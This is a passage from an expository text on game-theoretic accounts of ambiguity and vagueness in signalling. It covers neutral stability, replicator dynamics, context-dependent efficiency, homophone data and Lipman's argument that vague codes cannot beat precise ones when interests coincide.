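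With only two signals, a population also can't get stuck below the best possible score. For three equally common states, that score is 2, and every code that scores less fails one of Pawlowitsch's conditions. With a third signal, a population can get stuck below the best score again. If we add a fourth state to the stuck code above and have senders use signal 3 for it too, the resulting code is neutrally stable but scores 2, when the best possible score is 3.

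The answer changes if no two states are equally likely and no two signals have the same cost, as in the games Jäger (2008) studies in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*. The receiver no longer faces a tie, because the best guess for a shared signal is always the most common state that uses it. Codes with forced ambiguity can therefore be evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. In all of these stable codes, the states the receiver never guesses share the least costly signal with one state it does guess. In the boiler example, it made no difference which signal the clerk used for the two rare faults, but if one signal were slightly easier to send, the clerk would use it for both.

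But strictly stable codes aren't always the best ones. Jäger's example has three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one signal that is free and one that costs 0.1. Three codes are evolutionarily stable:

| States that share the free signal | Rate of success | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.68 |

In the last code, the population never communicates the second most common state, although it does communicate the rarest. Someone who used the costly signal for state 2 would lose payoff by sending it and be misunderstood, because receivers take that signal to mean state 3. No alternative strategy earns an equal payoff, so the population cannot drift away from this code. About 41 per cent of the population would have to change at the same time to replace it with the best code, which makes it harder to leave than the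 three-signal code that Pawlowitsch analysed.

### How often populations get stuck

A stability test shows only whether mutants can invade a population that has already reached a code. Huttegger and Zollman warn in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that a code can pass such a test even if a population is unlikely to reach it. To find out how likely a population is to reach a code, we need a model of how the population changes over time.

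The usual choice is the replicator dynamics. Let $s_k$ be the share of the population that uses pure strategy $k$, let $f_k$ be that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and let $\bar f$ be the average payoff of everyone. Then

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt}=s_k\,(f_k-\bar f).$$

In the replicator equation, strategies that do better than average spread, and those that do worse shrink. The equation can describe genetic inheritance or people imitating successful speakers. It has one line for each pure strategy, which makes 16 lines with two states and two signals and 729 with three of each, so solving it by hand is impractical. Even so, because sender and receiver always get the same payoff, the average payoff rises until the population stops changing.

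Where a population comes to rest depends on where it starts. A rest point is Lyapunov stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it after a small disturbance. With three equally common states and three signals, only the six one-to-one codes are asymptotically stable. Pawlowitsch uses a theorem by Immanuel Bomze to show that Lyapunov stability and neutral stability coincide in this game. After a small disturbance, a population at one of the stuck codes may therefore settle at slightly different values of $x$ and $y$, but it stays on the square. The square doesn't attract every nearby population, because a better code can get in at the corners. But a population that starts close enough to the middle of the square ends up on it, even if every strategy is present at the start.

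Evolution gets stuck with an ambiguous code fairly rarely. Skyrms reports simulations by Kevin Zollman with three states, signals and acts, in which 4.7 per cent of the runs ended at a partly ambiguous code and the rest at a one-to-one code. A stuck population still succeeds two times in three, so the average success rate over all runs is above 98 per cent. Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty" in 1996, but he writes "I was wrong" in the chapter.

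The loss can be much larger when there are more states. Suppose there are ten states and ten signals, nine signals are synonyms for state 1, and the tenth is used for the other nine states. With suitable probabilities, this code meets both of Pawlowitsch's conditions, yet it succeeds only two times in ten. The theorem doesn't show how often a population would end up with such a code.

### Unequal states

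When all states are equally common and all signals cost the same, the receiver of a shared signal is free to guess any of its states. The stuck codes in the square depend on this freedom. Pawlowitsch notes that when the states have unequal weights, the receiver should always guess the more important one, and concludes that the results explain homonymy only between equally important states.

Ambiguity can also survive with only two states. In one of Jäger's examples, the states have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and there is again one free signal and one that reduces the sender's payoff by 0.1. Everyone uses the free signal for both states and receivers take it to mean the common one, so they succeed three times in four. The best code would give an average payoff of 0.975. Nobody sends the other signal, but suppose more than 90 per cent of receivers would take it to mean the common state too.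 A sender who tried it for the rare state would then succeed less than 10 per cent of the time, which doesn't make up for the 0.1 reduction, so the ambiguous code is neutrally stable. With two equally common states and free signals, almost every starting point leads to a one-to-one code.

Huttegger (2007), in *Robustness in Signaling Games*, reports that in games with free signals and as many signals as states, almost all starting points lead to a one-to-one code only if there are exactly two states and they are equally likely. Jäger finds a similar problem with costly signals. Whenever there are at least two states and two signals, some region of starting points leads to codes that leave a useful signal unused.

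Skyrms describes a case in which one of two states occurs 90 per cent of the time and signals are free. Suppose receivers always guess the common state, half the senders always use signal 1 and the other half always use signal 2. Everyone succeeds nine times in ten without communicating anything. A receiver who begins to respond to the signals will be right only half the time, because the signals are uninformative. If the two states were equally likely, the same receiver would lose nothing by responding, so the population would not get stuck. As the probabilities become more unequal, the population gets stuck more easily but loses less by failing to communicate.

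A state's importance counts as well as its frequency. Predators may be rare, but a receiver who never expects one will do very badly. Skyrms suggests that high stakes can make up for low probability.

According to Jäger, the stuck codes in these games are vulnerable to drift, as they are in Pawlowitsch's. In the example with the costly signal, receivers can drift to a different interpretation of a signal they never get, and once fewer than 90 per cent take it to mean the common state, senders benefit from using it. Jäger proves that a finite series of steps, each neutral or favourable to the mutants, leads from any starting point to a code that communicates as many states as possible. As the table shows, these may not be the states that matter most. The steps may also take arbitrarily long if the population is large and mutations are rare.

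Jäger offers a possible historical case. In Proto-Germanic the long vowels *ā* and *ō* merged into *ō*, which left the language without a long *a*. Old High German regained one, probably several centuries later, through a seemingly unrelated change that lengthened short vowels in certain words. Jäger presents the link to neutral stability only as a hypothesis. The example shows that a language can leave a useful sound unused for centuries, but not that this happened because no speaker could gain by using it.

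### Mutation and other ways of changing

The replicator dynamics has no mutation, and adding it changes the codes in the square. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger added mutation to the game with two unequal states, so that a small, fixed fraction of offspring switch to a random strategy. As Skyrms explains, senders who always use signal 1 and senders who always use signal 2 do equally well when receivers ignore the signals, so selection doesn't change their proportions. Mutation does, because the more common type loses more members than it gains, and this shrinks the whole line of uninformative codes to one point.

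If the more common state has a probability below about 0.78, that point is unstable and the population develops a one-to-one code. Above about 0.79, the point attracts nearby populations, so some stay stuck. Both results assume that senders and receivers mutate at the same small rate. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, the point is unstable whatever the probabilities.

The case of three equally common states is harder to analyse fully, but the simulations that Skyrms reports always reached a code close to one-to-one, at mutation rates of both 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Real populations always have some mutation, so this is strong evidence against Pawlowitsch's square as an explanation for lasting ambiguity, and unequally common states remain a more credible one.

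Evolution is also less likely to get stuck if individuals tend to meet others of their own type, because speakers of a new code can then benefit from each other even while they are rare. When the states have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, Skyrms finds that the most resistant uninformative population becomes unstable once the degree of sorting reaches a value between 0.4 and 0.5, where 0 means random meetings and 1 means individuals meet only their own type.

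Huttegger asks whether the results depend on the exact form of the replicator equation. In one broader class of models, strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster, by any amount. In a still broader class, the population only has to move towards a better reply to its current state. The average payoff keeps rising in both classes, and one-to-one codes still attract the populations around them. Huttegger's argument is weaker for the stuck codes. Populations could approach the edge of the square and then turn away towards the places where a better code can invade, so some of these models might allow more escapes than the replicator dynamics, though the proof doesn't establish that any do.

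Two individuals who learn from experience can run into the same problem without any population. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) treats individual learning alongside evolution as a form of game dynamics. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each player starts with some inclination towards every choice, and a success makes the choice that led to it more likely. Suppose a pair has drifted into the three-state code above. The sender occasionally tries signal 2 for state 2, but the receiver has learned that signal 2 means state 1 and guesses wrong, so the attempt is not reinforced. Meanwhile, signal 3 succeeds for state 2 often enough to strengthen the habit of using it. To escape this code, the sender has to try the new use just when the receiver tries the new interpretation, and both experiments become rarer as the old habits grow stronger.

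## When does context make an ambiguous signal efficient?

So far the receiver has had only the signal to rely on, and avoidable ambiguity has nearly always been a disadvantage. But someone who hears "bank" usually has the rest of the sentence as context.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that ambiguity is an advantage when context helps resolve it, because a speaker wastes effort by spelling out what the listener can already work out. They were answering Noam Chomsky, who had said in 2002 that if we want never to misunderstand one another, "for that purpose language is not well designed", and had given ambiguity as an example.

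### Context as information

Suppose the heating firm now repairs boilers in homes and freezers in shops. A boiler can have fault 1 or fault 2, a freezer can have fault 3 or fault 4, and all four are equally common. The clerk signals the fault, and the engineer also sees the address, which shows whether the job is in a home or a shop.

Piantadosi and colleagues measure a listener's uncertainty by Shannon entropy. If meaning $m$ has probability $P(m)$, the entropy in bits is

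$$H[M]=-\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m),$$

where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An engineer who hasn't seen the address faces four equally likely faults, so the entropy is 2 bits. The average entropy that remains for someone who knows the context is

$$H[M\mid C]=-\sum_c P(c)\sum_m P(m\mid c)\log_2 P(m\mid c).$$

This is 1 bit for the engineer with the address, who has only two faults left to tell apart, so two signals are enough. A means fault 1 at a home and fault 3 at a shop, and B means fault 2 at a home and fault 4 at a shop. Anyone who read the firm's codebook without the addresses would call both signals ambiguous, but every visit succeeds because the engineer knows the address.

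The same reasoning works for any meanings and any contexts. If the context is informative about the meaning, $H[M\mid C]$ is smaller than $H[M]$, and a perfectly efficient code conveys only $H[M\mid C]$ bits. Claude Shannon proved that a code needs at least $H[M]$ bits to remove $H[M]$ bits of uncertainty without risking errors. The efficient code must therefore look ambiguous to anyone who doesn't have the context.

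This argument shows that the most compressed code is ambiguous, but not that ambiguous codes are efficient. The clerk could use A for both boiler faults and B for both freezer faults. That code is just as ambiguous as the good one, but the engineer learns nothing from it beyond what the address already shows. An efficient code uses the same word for meanings that turn up in different contexts. "Run" is a reasonable example, since few conversations are about both baseball and damaged tights.

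In *Language is only used for communication*, Svenonius objects that Piantadosi and colleagues misunderstood Chomsky, who studies language as a biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. The objection is fair about that capacity, because we can't tell what it evolved for from how a vocabulary distributes its meanings. But Chomsky also treats ambiguity as a sign that language is badly designed for communication, and the argument from context undermines that claim.

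### Reusing the cheap signals

Real signals also differ in how much effort they take. Words that are short, common and simple to pronounce are easier to use and understand than long, rare, awkward ones, but the supply of easy words is limited. Suppose one meaning has an easy word, another has a hard one, and listeners can tell the two meanings apart from context. Using the easy word for both saves effort whenever speakers mean the second, and loses nothing when they mean the first. Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that any unambiguous language can be made easier to use if at least two of its meanings rarely occur in the same context and working out the meaning doesn't take too much effort.

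We can put numbers on the second condition. A correct repair is worth 1 to the heating firm. The clerk has two short signals and two longer ones, and each longer signal costs $c$ more to send. The unambiguous code gives each fault its own signal, so every visit succeeds but half the calls need a long signal, and the average payoff is $1-c/2$. The ambiguous code uses only the short signals. Suppose, though, that with probability $e$ the engineer misreads the address and takes a home for a shop or a shop for a home. The engineer then brings the wrong part, so the average payoff is $1-e$. The ambiguous code is better when

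$$e<\frac{c}{2}.$$

If a long signal costs a tenth of the value of a repair, the firm should use the ambiguous code when the engineer misreads fewer than one address in twenty.

The limit is tighter in a more realistic example. A sensible unambiguous code would give the long signals to the rarest faults. If those faults make up a share $q$ of the calls, the condition becomes $e<qc$, so $e$ must be below one address in a hundred when $c$ and $q$ are both 0.1. If reading the address takes effort $d$ on every call, then $e+d$ has to be less than $qc$. If a wrong visit also does damage $L$ besides wasting the trip, the left side becomes $e(1+L)+d$. High stakes therefore justify longer signals. Piantadosi and colleagues give the example of pilots and soldiers, who say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of the names of the letters, which takes longer but prevents mistakes on a bad line. By contrast, the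 pronoun "she" could refer to almost anyone, but it is short and the listener usually knows who is meant.

Piantadosi and colleagues think $e$ and $d$ are both small enough to ignore in ordinary speech. They cite experiments in which listeners use context very quickly, and they follow the linguist Stephen Levinson, who holds that inferring meaning takes little effort and articulating it takes much more. Thomas Wasow and colleagues collected real misunderstandings caused by ambiguity, but had no way to estimate how often they happen. The numbers needed to settle the question are therefore missing, and the case for ignoring $e$ and $d$ rests on how rarely people notice being confused.

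An experiment by Victor Ferreira and colleagues supports the claim that speakers don't worry much about ambiguity. Participants who had to describe a bat next to a larger bat of the same kind said "small bat". When they had to describe a baseball bat next to the animal, they were much less likely to add anything to "bat". Piantadosi and colleagues infer that ambiguity seldom causes enough trouble to be worth avoiding. But the context in this experiment didn't settle which bat the speaker meant, and speakers often used the ambiguous word anyway, so they apparently don't check each time whether the listener can resolve it. If it is efficient for one word to have several meanings, this is probably because of how the vocabulary developed and has little to do with how careful individual speakers are.

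### When speaker and listener expect different things

The argument from entropy assumes that speaker and listener have similar expectations about what people are likely to say. Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) drop this assumption in *Compression without a common prior*. One of their examples is the sentence "Alice said that Bob lied to Eve", in which Eve may be the person Bob lied to or the person Alice was talking to. The ambiguous sentence is shorter than its clear alternatives, and in context people usually know which meaning the speaker intends.

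Suppose the speaker thinks that state $m$ has probability $P(m)$, while the listener thinks it is $Q(m)$. For every state, the two probabilities differ by at most a factor $\alpha$, so $Q(m)$ lies between $P(m)/\alpha$ and $\alpha P(m)$. Both have the same dictionary, which lists a long random string of 0s and 1s for each state. To communicate $m$, the speaker sends the beginning of its string, stopping as soon as no other state $z$ with $P(z) \geq P(m)/\alpha^2$ has a string that begins the same way. Among the states whose strings begin with those digits, the listener picks the one it thinks is most likely.

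The listener always picks the right one. Any other state $m'$ that still fits must have $P(m')<P(m)/\alpha^2$, and therefore

$$Q(m')\le\alpha P(m')<\frac{P(m)}{\alpha}\le Q(m).$$

On their own, the digits are highly ambiguous because they also fit many states that neither party considers likely. If both parties expected something else, the same digits would stand for a different state.

Signals get longer when the speaker and listener disagree about the probabilities. At most $\alpha^2/P(m)$ states can be as likely as the speaker's cut-off, so the speaker needs about $\log_2(1/P(m))+2\log_2\alpha$ digits, plus a small constant. The first term is what an ideal code would need if the two agreed exactly. If their probabilities can differ by a factor of 2, the speaker adds about two digits, and if they can differ by a factor of 8, about six. Braverman and Juba (2018) find in *The Price of Uncertain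 Priors in Source Coding* that very little of this extra length is avoidable if the listener must never make a mistake.

People who know each other well can speak more briefly and ambiguously than strangers can, and a speaker who is unsure what the listener expects should say more. This requires speakers to know roughly how far their own expectations are from the listener's. *Signaling Under Uncertainty* (Brochhagen, 2017) studies repeated exchanges between people who start with no common expectations. *Evolutionary stability of ambiguity in context signaling games* (Mühlenbernd, 2020) summarises the result: the advantage of ambiguity depends on how reliable the contextual cues are, and they are reliable when the two parties' expectations are close enough.

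### Whether a population would adopt an ambiguous code

Efficiency can explain why a population uses a code only if populations actually reach that code. Santana (2013) simulated populations playing a signalling game in which more complex signalling strategies reduce payoffs more, and receivers can combine the signal with independent information about the state. The published version, *Ambiguity in Cooperative Signaling*, appeared in 2014.

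Mühlenbernd analyses a small version of the heating firm's problem, with four states, four signals and two contexts that receivers always read correctly. In a population that uses the unambiguous code, a mutant receiver might interpret A as fault 1 at a home and fault 3 at a shop, do the same with B for faults 2 and 4, and still understand the other two signals. This receiver does as well as everyone else, so the mutation can spread by chance. Once enough receivers have it, senders who give up the two extra signals avoid the payoff loss from the extra precision and are still understood. If that loss is 0.03, senders benefit from switching when more than 94 per cent of receivers use the context.

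This kind of drift does not lead back, because a receiver who ignores the context fails half the time with ambiguous senders. Unlike the neutrally stable codes in the last section, this ambiguous code communicates every state and is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

Santana gave some results from memory when answering questions about the work. Without the contextual information, unambiguous signallers always took over. With it, ambiguous signallers usually took over populations of 1,000, even when the cost was only 0.005. Results from random starting populations depended more on the cost. At a cost of 0.01, ambiguity had very little advantage, and at about 0.1, almost no populations moved towards an unambiguous code.

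Mühlenbernd objects that Santana looked at only one of four possible cases. Using the context may cost the receiver something too. Putty-nosed monkeys use the same kind of call for an eagle, a fight among baboons and a falling tree, so a monkey that hears it may have to look around before it can respond. Which code is evolutionarily stable depends on who pays:

| Extra signals cost the sender | Using context costs the receiver | Evolutionarily stable code |
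|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Ambiguous |
| No | Yes | Unambiguous |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

When both codes are stable, rare bursts of mutation push the population from one to the other, and in the long run it spends nearly all its time at the code that takes less effort. This is the ambiguous code if receivers need less effort to use the context than senders need to be precise.

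These results cover only two codes. The game allows 256 sender strategies and 65,536 receiver strategies, so Mühlenbernd let populations of 100 simulated agents start with random strategies and copy more successful agents. Mühlenbernd ran each of eight versions 1,000 times. In many runs the agents hadn't settled on a shared code after 10,000 steps, but when they did settle on one, it was always one of three kinds. Two were the codes already described. The third was partly ambiguous, with one signal for two states in different contexts and a separate signal for each of the other two states. This third kind was the most common outcome in all eight versions.

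For the heating firm, the partly ambiguous code would use A for faults 1 and 3, B for fault 2 and one long signal for fault 4. Its payoff is $1-e/2-c/4$, halfway between the payoffs of the other two codes, so it is never the single best choice. Mühlenbernd attributes its success to compatibility. Users of the fully ambiguous and the unambiguous codes understand each other three times in four, whereas users of the partly ambiguous code succeed seven times in eight with either group. A mixed population therefore tends to move towards the partly ambiguous code. When senders and receivers both lose 0.01 in payoff for each extra signal or use of context, 39.2 per cent of starting mixtures of the three codes end there, and 30.4 per cent end at each of the others.

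The compromise loses this advantage when the two costs differ by more than about 0.03. By the long-run test, a population would still spend most of its time using whichever extreme code has the lower cost. The compromise's success also depends on starting from a random mixture, and languages don't begin that way. The simulations do show that a population can reach an efficient, partly ambiguous code without anyone planning it.

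Linguists have applied games with context to grammar. Mühlenbernd describes one in which Gerhard Jäger modelled the markers that distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object. Listeners can often do without these markers because they can guess, for example, that a person ate a loaf of bread and not the reverse. The codes that last longest in this game closely match the case systems of the world's languages, many of which mark only some subjects or objects. Ashwini Deo modelled verbs in a similar way. The German "Ich arbeite" can mean "I am working" or "I work", and listeners have to tell which is meant from the context.

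### Costly signals without context

An ambiguous signal can be efficient without context if a response that nearly fits the state is almost as good as one that fits exactly. A cost per signal is then enough to keep the vocabulary small, as it was earlier for states between 0 and 1. Cailin O'Connor's *Ambiguity is Kinda Good Sometimes* proves this for any fixed cost, however small, and extends the result to costs that fall as the vocabulary grows.

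O'Connor also gives examples with finitely many states. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely states in a row, the payoff is $N$ minus the distance between the guess and the state, and each signal costs $a$. With $n$ signals that each cover an equal stretch, the average distance is about $N/4n$, so the total loss is

$$\frac{N}{4n}+an,$$

which is smallest near $n=\sqrt{N/4a}$. For 100 states, the best number of signals is 5 if each costs 1, and 2 if each costs 5. For 1,000 states and a cost of 1, it is 16.

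This explains a different kind of signal from "bank". Vervet monkeys give the same alarm for a hawk whether it is near or far. Diving for the nearest bush may not always be the ideal response, but it is always a fairly good one, so a monkey can act on the alarm without ever learning the exact state. In the terms used here, the alarm is general, and O'Connor's model fits it. Santana's model fits "dangerous", which people say of both rattlesnakes and scheming colleagues. No single response is useful for both, so the listener has to work out from context which kind of danger is meant.

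Context also affects general words like "tall", since a tall jockey is shorter than a tall basketball player. But Lipman replies that this doesn't explain vagueness, because the cut-off for "tall" could be sharp in each context.

### What people do in the laboratory

Mühlenbernd, Wacewicz and Żywiczyński (2022), in *The Evolution of Ambiguity in Sender—Receiver Signaling Games*, had 25 pairs of people play signalling games online. The states were an apple, a banana and some grapes, and the signals were symbols such as $ and &, which had no meaning at the start. Each pair played 30 rounds together, taking turns as sender. Each successful round earned both players 10 points, worth 10 pence.

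In the games with context, the receiver also saw a box showing two of the fruits, one of which was correct. One fruit could appear in either context and the other two in only one each, so a pair of players could use the same symbol for those two and still succeed every time. Ten pairs played this game with three symbols, enough for one per fruit. Ten more played it with two symbols, so some fruits had to share a symbol, and five played an ordinary signalling game with three symbols and no context.

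| Game | Simulated populations | Pairs of people |
|---|---|---|
| Three symbols, no context | 86% unambiguous, 14% imperfect | 5 of 5 unambiguous |
| Three symbols, context | 34% unambiguous, 35% ambiguous and perfect, 31% imperfect | 8 of 10 unambiguous, 1 imperfect, 1 failed |
| Two symbols, context | 44% ambiguous and perfect, 56% imperfect | 7 of 10 ambiguous and perfect, 3 failed |

In the game with three symbols and context, the simulated populations were as likely to reach a perfect ambiguous code as an unambiguous one. All eight pairs of people who reached a perfect code used an unambiguous one. If both kinds had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been 1 in 256. Mühlenbernd and colleagues suggest that people think about what their partner will do. Both players want to succeed, so each can rely on the other to use signals consistently, and a code that also depends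 on the context gives them one more thing to coordinate on.

This result isn't evidence against the efficiency argument, because players lost nothing by using the third symbol. In the heating example, $c$ would be 0, and the ambiguous code couldn't be better however rarely the engineer made mistakes. If using the context takes any effort, the unambiguous code is strictly better, and the players chose it. In the game with two symbols, where players needed a context-dependent code, most pairs worked one out, although three in ten failed to do so in 30 rounds. A fairer test would charge players for each extra symbol. Mühlenbernd and colleagues propose that later experiments include signalling costs, larger groups and partly conflicting interests.

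### Homophones in real vocabularies

If languages reuse their easiest words, then short, common and easily pronounced words should have the most meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this on a database of English, German and Dutch. They counted how many words shared each pronunciation, as "we" and "wee" do, and counted a word used as both a noun and a verb, such as "experiment", as two words. The 65,417 English pronunciations stood for 77,243 words, an average of 1.18 each. The averages for German and Dutch were 1.03 and 1.05.

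In English, German and Dutch, pronunciations with fewer syllables had more meanings, and so did more frequent ones. Both effects remained when the analysis controlled for the other factors. Pronunciations whose sound sequences were more typical of the language also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but in English the main analysis showed a barely significant effect in the opposite direction.

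They also counted the related senses of 25,293 English nouns, verbs and adjectives in the dictionary database WordNet. Nouns had 2.0 senses on average, adjectives 2.5 and verbs 3.3, and words that were easier by any of the three measures tended to have more senses. A third test, which counted the words that each syllable appears in, gave mostly the same result, except that longer German syllables appeared in more words than shorter ones.

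Frequency is a difficult measure here because a word with more meanings has more uses and so will be more common anyway. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that a word with $k$ meanings should then be only about $k$ times as common as a word with one, but frequency in the data rises much faster than that. Their reply helps only if the different meanings are about equally common. The results for word length avoid the problem with frequency. As Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge, though, the three languages are closely related, so they aren't three independent tests.

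They end by asking what theory other than efficiency could predict ambiguity in just these words. One answer is chance. Suppose a language has 10,000 words, each given a form at random. Half are short, drawn from 1,000 possible forms, and half are long, drawn from a million. About 99 per cent of the short words will then share their form with another word, compared with 0.5 per cent of the long ones. Short words are much more ambiguous, although their forms were not chosen for efficiency.

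In *Why do human languages have homophones?* (2020), Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen compared the vocabularies of English, German, Dutch, French and Japanese with artificial ones that had the same distribution of word lengths and the same typical sound sequences. If there were pressure to reuse short, typical words for several meanings, the real vocabularies should have had more homophones than the artificial ones, especially among those words. They had fewer, and their homophones were less concentrated in those words. Trott and Bergen concluded that homophones are a by-product of other features of a language, and that there may even be pressure against them. In *Languages are efficient, but for whom?* (2022), they found that the most frequent forms also have fewer homophones than their sounds would predict, which they attribute to the effort listeners would need to resolve the same ambiguity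 again and again.

This removes most of the support that homophone counts gave Piantadosi and colleagues. It doesn't affect their argument that sharing a word is efficient when context separates its meanings, but it does suggest that languages share forms less than they could. The artificial vocabularies also have built-in features that may be products of efficiency, such as the large number of short words in every language. If speakers prefer short words, some homophones will follow, even if the homophones themselves benefit nobody.

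Related senses, such as those of "run", arise when speakers extend a word they already know, not when two unrelated words happen to sound alike. A listener can often guess the new sense from the old one. Trott and Bergen's comparison with random forms doesn't apply to this process, so the WordNet results are the better evidence for reuse. However, speakers have more occasions to extend common words, and the results could reflect that instead of a preference for easy words.

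## Why can a vague language not beat a precise one when both sides want the same thing?

People have a reason to let one word cover several states when signals are scarce or costly, or when context helps. These reasons don't explain vagueness, because they would apply equally if every word had a sharp boundary. In 1999 Lipman asked why people who want to understand each other use so many vague words, and the paper's entire abstract is "I don't know."

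English speakers could agree that "tall" means over 6 foot 2, or set a separate cutoff for each kind of person, such as 15 inches for newborns and 6 foot 10 for professional basketball players. According to standard game theory, speaker and listener would then do at least as well as they do with the vague word, and usually better. Yet every known society uses vague words, and banning them would plainly make conversation harder. Lipman concludes that something is wrong "with the model, not the world". He doesn't prove that vagueness must arise, but he thinks it is useful, and he explains in the 2025 postscript that he wanted economists to look for models that could show why.

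### Why mixing cannot raise the best payoff

The model is the signalling game with common interest, with a state $h$ and any number of signals. Let $V(s_1,s_2)$ be the expected payoff of both parties when the sender uses the pure strategy $s_1$ and the receiver uses $s_2$. A mixed strategy $\sigma_1$ gives each $s_1$ a probability $\sigma_1(s_1)$, and $\sigma_2$ does the same for the receiver. The payoff from a mixed pair is then

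$$V(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\sum_{s_1}\sum_{s_2}\sigma_1(s_1)\,\sigma_2(s_2)\,V(s_1,s_2).$$

The weights add up to 1, so this is an average of the payoffs from pure pairs. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so some pure pair does at least as well as the mixed pair.

Now suppose that the mixed pair reaches the highest payoff possible in the game, $V^*$. No pure pair can score more than $V^*$. If any pure pair with positive weight scored less, the average would fall below $V^*$, so every one of them scores exactly $V^*$. Each of them is also a Nash equilibrium, because a party who changed strategy alone would change the payoff of both, and that payoff is already as high as it can be. This is Lipman's first theorem. He calls the proof "almost trivial" and notes that the result is little more than a corollary of one that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley published in 1996. (Some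 games have no best code, only codes that come closer and closer to a limit. A pure code then comes as close to the limit as we like.)

This explains the earlier result for the speaker who tosses a coin over someone of 185 cm. When the listener takes "short" to mean 185, this speaker's success rate is the average of the rates of two speakers who always use the same word for that height, one who succeeds two times in three and one who succeeds one time in three.

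The averaging argument doesn't depend on the number of signals, so a blurred boundary can't do better than a sharp one even when there are only two signals for infinitely many heights.

Common interest matters only at the last step. If the two parties had different payoffs, each party's payoff would still be an average, but the sender's best pure pair might be one the receiver would abandon. This is why noise can help parties whose interests conflict, as Lipman accepts.

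A code can be unclear even if it involves no random choice. Suppose that three boiler faults are equally common and that faults 1 and 2 need the same part. The clerk sends A for faults 1 and 3 and B for fault 2. A leaves the engineer unsure which part to bring, because it only lowers the probability that the part for faults 1 and 2 is needed from two thirds to a half. Lipman's second theorem covers codes of this kind. There, a code is precise only if it is pure and uses the same signal for any two states in which the parties would rank the possible acts in the same order, as they would for faults 1 and 2. Whenever a best code exists, some code that is precise in this stricter sense is equally good.

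Suppose a best pure code gives different signals to two states in which the sender ranks the receiver's responses in the same order. In each state, the sender must like the response to that state's signal at least as much as the response to the other signal, or the code could be improved. Since the ranking is the same in both states, the sender must be indifferent between the two responses, so using one signal for both states loses nothing.

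The second theorem doesn't remove forced ambiguity. If four faults need four different parts and the clerk has two signals, every pure code counts as precise, even one that uses signal A for three of the faults. Égré and Spector also doubt that the definition has much to do with vagueness. If someone asks whether Dana was born on a Monday or a Tuesday, "Dana is 28 years old" is irrelevant but not vague. Their objection is reasonable, and the case against vague words rests mainly on the first theorem.

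### Meeting a stranger at the airport

Lipman's *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language* (1999) gives an example in which we can calculate the loss. You have to collect Mr X at the airport but have never met him. A friend who knows his height can describe him only as "short" or "tall". At the airport you find Mr X and two strangers. You can see who is tallest and who is shortest, but not their exact heights, and you have time to ask only one of them. You and your friend each get a payoff of 1 if you ask Mr X and 0 otherwise. The three heights are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

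If Mr X's height is $h$, each stranger is shorter than he is with probability $h$. He is therefore the tallest of the three with probability $h^2$, the shortest with probability $(1-h)^2$, and in the middle with probability $2h(1-h)$. Suppose that your friend says "tall" for heights above some cut-off $c$, and that you ask the tallest person when you hear "tall" and the shortest when you hear "short". You succeed with probability

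$$\int_0^c(1-h)^2\,dh+\int_c^1h^2\,dh=\frac{7}{12}-\left(c-\frac12\right)^2.$$

The best cut-off is ½, which gives a success rate of 7/12, or about 0.583. With no description, you would succeed one time in three.

Lipman proves that the best two-word code puts the cut-off at the median height for any number of strangers and any continuous distribution of heights. With ten strangers, the two words raise your chance of picking the right person from 9 to 18 per cent. With two strangers, you could add a third word for heights between 1/3 and 2/3 and ask the person of middle height when you hear it. This raises the success rate to 63 per cent. A fourth word would add nothing, because you have only three people to choose from.

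The game also has a worse equilibrium. Your friend uses one word for heights between about 0.21 and 0.79 and the other word for heights outside that range. You ask the middle person when you hear the first word, and toss a coin between the tallest and the shortest when you hear the second. Neither of you can do better by changing strategy alone, but you succeed only 43 per cent of the time. You are the only one who randomizes, since your friend uses each word for a fixed set of heights.

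The two of you could improve this code by taking turns to adjust it. If you stop flipping the coin and always ask the tallest person when you hear the second word, the success rate stays the same. Your friend's best response is then to use the second word only for heights above 2/3, which raises the success rate to 0.48. If you then ask the shortest person when you hear the first word, it rises to 0.56, and if your friend moves the boundary to ½, it rises to 0.58.

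Lipman also considers a friend who uses the words vaguely, saying "short" below 1/3 and "tall" above 2/3, and choosing at random in between, with the probability of "tall" rising with height. This can't be an equilibrium, because at a height of 0.6, "tall" succeeds 36 per cent of the time and "short" 16 per cent, so your friend does better by always saying "tall" at that height.

A friend who uses "tall" this way is like one who draws a new cut-off for each description, so by the formula above, the loss from this vagueness is the average of $(c-\frac12)^2$ over those cut-offs. If the probability of "tall" rises evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the loss is 1/108.

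| How your friend uses the two words | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.333 |
| One for middling heights, the other for both extremes | 0.430 |
| Random cut-off anywhere on the scale | 0.500 |
| Random cut-off between 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.574 |
| Fixed cut-off at ½ | 0.583 |

### Explanations that seem obvious

The most common explanation for vagueness is that speakers can't see exactly how tall someone is. Lipman replies that the state in the game can be whatever the speaker does see. The speaker then has a belief about the height, and the best code draws a sharp line between beliefs. In the airport game, the advantage of "tall" over "short" at height $h$ is $h^2-(1-h)^2=2h-1$. This is linear in $h$, so the speaker should say "tall" whenever the expected height is above ½, however uncertain the speaker is about the actual height.

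If you checked with a tape measure, you would find that your friend calls people of height 0.52 "tall" on some days and "short" on others. Poor eyesight can therefore produce the gradual pattern of use that we observe, but the pattern doesn't help either of you. You would succeed more often if your friend saw better.

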